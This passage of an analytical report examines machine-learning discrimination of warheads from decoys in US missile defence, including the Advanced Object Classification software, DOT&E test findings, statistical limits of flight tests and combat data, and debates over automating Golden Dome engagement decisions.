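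The same random split put all six shapes into both the training and test sets, so it did not test the network on an unseen decoy. A stricter experiment would leave out one kind of debris during training, or add decoys that wobble like warheads, and then count how often the network classifies these objects as cones. It would also combine the three cone labels, because mistaking one possible warhead for another matters much less than mistaking a warhead for debris. Novelty detection could help with a new shape, but an object built to move and reflect like a known warhead would not look novel.

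Noise also matters more at longer distances. Wei and colleagues added noise 12 decibels below the signal, so the signal was about 16 times as strong as the noise. An echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so a radar twice as far away would receive one-sixteenth of the power, and the echo would be about as strong as the noise. Wei and colleagues simulated eight objects with three basic shapes and report that their method of combining radars worked well with several kinds of classifier.

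### Advanced Object Classification

The clearest public evidence of machine learning in US missile defence is a Missile Defense Agency notice seeking companies to help with version 1.1 of Advanced Object Classification (AOC), software for the Upgraded Early Warning Radars. The agency, which had been testing and fielding version 1.0, asked for replies by 17 October 2025. AOC contains 37 algorithms meant to classify objects more accurately when an attacker uses countermeasures, and it "uses machine learning to improve overall classification results".

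The software is cheaper and quicker to install because it requires no change to the radars, the signals they transmit or the format of the messages they send to fire control. AOC therefore has to extract more from much the same measurements. If a warhead and a decoy produce the same echoes, no algorithm can separate them using those echoes alone, so 37 algorithms can all fail. Unless the message format already has room for it, AOC also cannot send fire control new information, such as a measure of uncertainty.

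These radars work in the ultra-high-frequency band, at wavelengths between 10 cm and 1 metre, whereas most published micro-Doppler work assumes about 3 cm. At 70 cm, the 218 Hz shift from the wobbling cone would be only 9 Hz, and the radar would have to observe the cone for longer to measure it. The academic results are therefore a poor guide to AOC, even if the simulations are accurate.

For version 1.1, the agency wants the classification database stored as a plain file that its staff can edit without recompiling the software. They could then respond to a new threat without going back to the developer for "software updates, assessments, or other modifications". An editable database would also make it easier to narrow criteria that are too broad, as Patriot's were when it shot down the Tornado in 2003.

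Easy changes can also introduce errors. Suppose the file lists warheads as 1.5 to 2 metres long, and an analyst extends the range to 2.5 metres because of a new missile. The software will then also treat 2.3-metre debris as a possible warhead. Somebody therefore has to rerun the old tests after every change, including those on objects the change was not meant to affect. The notice does not specify who would do this, or whether the file would contain the learned part of the classifier.

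The Space Force has tested the effect of AOC on one radar, at Clear in Alaska. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a chapter of its annual report, lists an operational test there in April and May 2025, after the upgrade. The testers used simulation. DOT&E approved their plan but did not observe the test, and the public chapter does not include the result.

### Making more missile signatures

To train such software, engineers need signatures of many missiles, including ones they have never measured. MIT Lincoln Laboratory says it has used sensor data to characterise hundreds of missile threats, including attacks by Iran and the Houthis. It used these data to develop a program that generates radar signatures, within physical constraints, for a broad range of possible missile configurations. The laboratory has passed the program to the Missile Defense Agency and to companies, which can use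 it to train and test classifiers.

Physical constraints should help, because a generator without them could produce signatures that no solid object has, and time spent training a classifier on those would be wasted. Varying the missile's design in the simulation also gives the classifier some training on missiles that an opponent might build later. The laboratory says that the resulting algorithms "will enhance the robustness of defense systems", but gives no figures.

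Using the generator for both training and testing would be risky. If it makes every decoy wobble by more than 12°, a classifier could learn to call everything above 12° a decoy and score 100% on generated test data. It would then mistake a real decoy that wobbles by 8° for a warhead. Developers can check the classifier against measured data, but only if they keep some of those data out of both the generator and the training set. For example, they could hold back every recording of one missile type or all recordings from the most recent attacks.

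### Combining radars and estimating doubt

In its 2024 *24.B Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR) Proposal Submission Instructions*, the Missile Defense Agency invited small companies to design software that combines data from different sensors, gives class probabilities and uses the estimated confidence to decide when to engage. According to the agency, existing machine-learning methods often have no proper way to handle differences between sensors, limited viewing angles and uncertain data. The agency also warned that unexpected objects may appear and that prior information may be wrong.

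The agency wanted to improve on or replace several established methods, including Dempster–Shafer theory, one of the methods that Wei and colleagues describe for combining radars. In this theory, a radar can assign part of its weight to "unknown". For two radars, the combined weight of "warhead" is

[*m*₁(W)*m*₂(W) + *m*₁(W)*m*₂(U) + *m*₁(U)*m*₂(W)] / *N*,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two radars' weights, W stands for warhead and U for unknown. *N* rescales the results so that they add up to one after the software discards the combinations that contradict each other.

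If both radars give 0.54 to warhead, 0.15 to decoy, 0.08 to debris and 0.23 to unknown, the combined weight of warhead rises to 0.74 and that of unknown falls to 0.07. This is reasonable if the radars provide independent evidence. If both classifiers were trained on the same flawed simulation, the second radar adds much less evidence, but the formula lowers the weight of unknown just as much. Wei and colleagues' adjustment for each radar's reliability can reveal a radar with a poor view, but it may not reveal an error in a simulation used to train all the classifiers.

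The first phase of the project was limited to six months and $150,000, plus an optional $5,000 for assistance, and called for substitute objects instead of real threats. Only the second phase would use realistic threat data. The research call is evidence of what the agency wanted in 2024, but doesn't show that anybody has since built it.

None of the public accounts of AOC, the signature generator or this call gives error rates for unfamiliar decoys, compares confidence with accuracy, or reports results against inputs altered to deceive the classifier. They also don't describe how an operator could find out why the software chose a label. The agency may have this information but not publish it, since secrecy is normal practice. Companies with these research contracts must submit any paper, article or speech about the work to the agency at least 45 days before release, and the agency can refuse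 permission. The lack of published tests is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has run them.

### DOT&E's findings for fiscal 2025

DOT&E has published a general assessment of missile defence for fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025. The assessment evaluates complete weapon systems rather than their classifiers.

| System | What it has demonstrated | Gaps in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
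| Ground-based Midcourse Defense | Defence against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures and ranges above 3,000 km | Few realistic countermeasures and raid sizes in tests |
| Aegis | Midcourse intercepts, including of missiles whose parts separate in complex ways | Some threat types, features and raid sizes |
| THAAD | Intercepts of short- to intermediate-range missiles near the end of flight | More complex engagements and raids |
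| Patriot | Defence of a limited area against missiles and aircraft | No accredited simulation model |

DOT&E's finding on the Ground-based Midcourse Defense is more favourable than the public test record of 2010, when no test of the system had included countermeasures designed to defeat it. The finding depends on support from the full network of sensors. DOT&E doesn't define "simple" or say how many missiles, and the finding doesn't extend to decoys that closely imitate a warhead.

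DOT&E lists realistic threats as the first of the five main challenges. It has reported since fiscal 2021 that opponents develop missiles faster than the agency develops targets and threat models. It also says that the agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate one new capability rather than to stage realistic combat. DOT&E wants more tests in which engineers can systematically vary the threat's properties. Such tests could show how closely a decoy must resemble a warhead before a learned classifier fails.

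Accredited simulation comes second. Accreditation is a formal decision that a model is good enough for a particular use, and DOT&E wants people independent of the developer to make it. These testers need real measurements to compare with the model's results, so a shortage of realistic flight tests also weakens the simulations. Independent testers have been accrediting models faster, but the office still sees significant gaps, such as in models of the debris left by an intercept. That debris could matter for discrimination, because the radar must find any remaining warheads among the fragments.

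The agency had also been developing a digital simulation of the entire missile defence. In February 2025, Sherman reported in *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap* that the agency had withdrawn the funding, and that the gap affected the assessment of new interceptors. DOT&E later confirmed that the project lost its funding in fiscal 2024 and did not regain it in 2025. DOT&E considers such a tool necessary to fully assess the effectiveness of the missile defence.

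Other spending on simulation increased. The Missile Defense Agency's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2025) lists $5.1 million for accrediting models in fiscal 2024, $9.7 million in 2025 and a request for $9.9 million in 2026. This is consistent with the faster accreditation that DOT&E reports. But accurate models of separate radars and interceptors do not show how errors spread between them, as a simulation of the whole system is meant to do.

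On 23 June 2025, the Long Range Discrimination Radar, also at Clear, had its first flight test with a live target representing an intercontinental missile. According to Hair's *Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) successfully tracks ballistic missile during test (FTX-26a)* (2025), an aircraft launched the target over the northern Pacific, and the target flew more than 2,000 km off the coast of Alaska. The radar tracked it and reported the data, which the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system used to simulate an engagement without launching an interceptor.

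The early warning radar at Clear also tracked the target, so AOC may have had a chance to classify a real object. Neither Hair nor DOT&E reports whether it did, or whether the new radar correctly picked out a warhead among decoys. Tracking a group of objects is necessary for discrimination, but a radar can track every object accurately and still label the wrong one a warhead.

The Space Force accepted the radar for missile warning and tracking on 4 December 2025. USSF Combat Forces Command's *Combat Forces Command Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) operational acceptance* describes the radar's missile defence algorithms as "proven". The June flight supports this claim for tracking one target, and the radar had also completed a trial period and ground tests. Public evidence doesn't support the claim for discrimination against advanced countermeasures.

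### Ten successes without a failure

Flight tests are expensive, so there will never be many of them, and this limits what they can prove. Suppose a system has a probability *p* of failing in each test and the tests are independent. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with such a run at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 0.05:

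*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For ten successes, *p* is 0.26. A system that fails 26% of the time would still pass ten tests in a row about once in 20 attempts.

| Successes without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

After ten successes in ten flights, the failure rate could be close to zero, but the flights alone cannot rule out a rate as high as 26%. Engineers often have other evidence, such as ground tests of each component. If one of the ten flights fails, the upper limit rises to 39%.

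The calculation also assumes that future attacks resemble the tests. Suppose 70% of an opponent's missiles carry decoys like those tested and 30% carry a new kind. The ten successes set no upper limit on the failure rate against the new kind, which could be as high as 100%. The upper limit for the whole attack is therefore 0.7 × 26% + 0.3 × 100%, or about 48%. Ten more successful tests against the old decoys would lower it only to about 40%, while even a few tests against the new kind could show whether the classifier works on it at all.

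Firing several interceptors helps less if the problem is discrimination. Suppose each interceptor fails 26% of the time. If the failures are independent, all four interceptors in a salvo fail only 0.5% of the time. Now suppose half of that 26% comes from the classifier choosing the wrong object and sending every interceptor to it. All four then miss the warhead at least 13% of the time, even if the remaining mechanical failures are independent. A defence could reduce this risk by aiming at more than one object, but that would use up interceptors faster.

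Simulation can provide thousands of trials, and after 10,000 without a failure the formula gives a limit of 0.03%. That figure applies only to simulated engagements. If the simulated decoys are unrealistic, more runs will make the estimate more precise but no more accurate, which is why DOT&E stresses accreditation so heavily.

### Combat data from the Middle East

Recent wars have provided far more observations of real missiles than the test programme could. Aegis ships engaged Iranian missiles aimed at Israel in fiscal 2024 and 2025. In 2025, THAAD helped defend Israel against Iranian and Houthi missiles, and transportable radars tracked missiles in raids. During the 12-day war between Iran and Israel, Iran launched a salvo at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar. DOT&E says Patriot "showed some capability" against a raid there. It also calls the Missile Defense Agency's analysis of real events highly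 valuable for judging performance, improving software and choosing what to add to tests.

Combat includes things that a test planner may overlook, such as missiles that break up, bad weather, tired crews and several systems firing at once. It also provides signatures of missiles that an opponent built for its own use, and these signatures are the best available check on a simulator. Lincoln Laboratory's generator uses them directly.

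These data mainly concern regional defence. DOT&E does not list the Ground-based Midcourse Defense, which protects the United States against longer-range missiles, among the systems used in these battles. Intercepts near the end of flight can take place in the atmosphere, where drag separates light decoys from heavy warheads, so they provide little evidence about objects that coast together in space. Even the longer-range missiles in these wars may not have carried the decoys that another country would use.

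Combat also leaves developers uncertain about the correct labels. Engineers know which object in a test represents the warhead because they built the target, but in a war an interceptor may destroy an object before anyone can examine it. If the software labels a piece of debris "warhead" and the interceptor hits it, the recording could enter the next training set with the wrong label. Impacts on the ground reveal some missed warheads, but a missile that lands in the sea or fails by itself may leave little evidence. Labels from combat therefore need checking, which analysts can do by comparing data from several sensors and examining recovered wreckage.

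The number of missiles also exaggerates the amount of independent evidence. Suppose a defence stops 100 missiles in ten raids of ten. If the outcomes were independent, the highest compatible failure rate would be 3%. But missiles in one raid often have the same design, path and weather. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of observations by

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*,

where *m* is the number in each group and *r* measures how similar their outcomes tend to be. With *m* at 10 and *r* at 0.5, the 100 missiles provide about as much evidence as 18 independent ones. The highest compatible failure rate is then about 15%.

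Independent assessors also need access to the recordings. DOT&E does not have the US Army's data on Patriot's performance in Ukraine, so it cannot use them to check the Army's conclusions. Combat can also lead to hurried changes. Developers have updated THAAD's software in response to real events, and DOT&E says these updates should still go through operational testing. An update that corrects one error may introduce another, and the opponent has also learned from the attack that exposed the first error.

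### Golden Dome and automated decisions

Golden Dome is a planned missile defence system for the United States, with sensors and interceptors on the ground and in orbit. DefenseScoop's *Missile Defense Agency looking to upgrade algorithms to improve object classification* links the AOC request to this programme, although AOC began earlier. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in Golden Dome's command and control.

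The programme's manager, General Michael Guetlein, described a plan in September 2026 in which a person could approve every decision in peacetime and the system could move towards "more and more automation" as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme and agree that it needs automation. They argue that no human chain of command can act on thousands of tracks in the time available. An operator who spent ten seconds on each of 200 objects would need 33 minutes, about as long as the entire flight of an intercontinental missile.

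Interceptors in orbit would have even less time, because they can reach a rising missile only while its engines burn. But an attacker normally releases the warhead and decoys after that phase, so a successful early intercept would avoid much of the midcourse discrimination problem. This is one of the better arguments for putting interceptors in space. The software would still have to distinguish an attack from a harmless launch, and later layers would have to deal with any missiles that got through.

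Bayes' rule partly supports Guetlein's sliding scale. Suppose a sensor reading is 1,000 times likelier if a launch is an attack than if it is harmless. In peacetime, with starting odds of attack of 1 to 10,000, the reading raises the probability of an attack to only 9%, so a person should check. During a war, with starting odds of 1 to 1, the same reading raises it to 99.9%. Automatic action is then much safer if the ratio is still 1,000, but jamming and decoys may lower the ratio just as the starting odds rise.

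Gopalaswamy and Dant object that nobody has publicly settled who would decide that the threat has accelerated, or which engagements the system should refuse. An opponent could also learn what makes the system more automatic and provoke the change on purpose. They found no contract award for the rules that connect sensors to interceptors, for a model for rehearsing those rules, or for a test to prove them. They propose writing the rules in advance and practising them, and point to Israel's Home Front Command, where a radar detection can trigger a public warning within seconds without human approval.

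A false warning sends people to shelters unnecessarily, while a false engagement can waste an interceptor or kill a friendly crew, as Patriot did in 2003. The Israeli example therefore supports automatic warnings more strongly than automatic firing. But human control has failed too, so a fair assessment of automation has to compare its errors with those people make under the same pressure. In January 2024, an attack drone reached Tower 22, a US base in Jordan, as a friendly drone was returning. Nobody fired an interceptor, and the attack killed three soldiers.

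Sceptics can also point to JASON's 2010 argument that a capable attacker can add countermeasures that the defence cannot handle at a reasonable extra cost. Faster classification does not remove this problem, because a classifier can only tell warheads from decoys if they differ measurably. Supporters can reply that more sensors and an earlier chance to intercept make the attacker's task harder. The flight tests published so far cannot settle the dispute because they involved few missiles and simple countermeasures.

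The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, has asked for software to supply some of the information for such decisions. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that the software should combine satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports into "actionable, confidence-scored alerts". An alert could go to an analyst, a human-supervised automated process or a fully automated one. The unit acknowledges that existing tools struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects and to keep threat models current.

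Under the request, results should appear within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. Companies must also show a significant improvement in accuracy over existing systems, but Peck reports no minimum score and no requirement that a system's stated confidence match its accuracy. An automated process with a threshold of 95% or lower will act on an alert marked 95% that an analyst could have questioned. If the scores were as misleading as those in the Air Force experiment of 2021, most of the automated actions would be wrong.

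A buyer could test the scores before allowing automatic use. The software would need 59 independent alerts in a row without an error to show, at 95% confidence, that no more than 5% of such alerts are wrong, and 299 to show that no more than 1% are. The buyer would also have to repeat the test for each important type of threat, because a long run of correct alerts about familiar missiles provides little evidence about a missile with new decoys.
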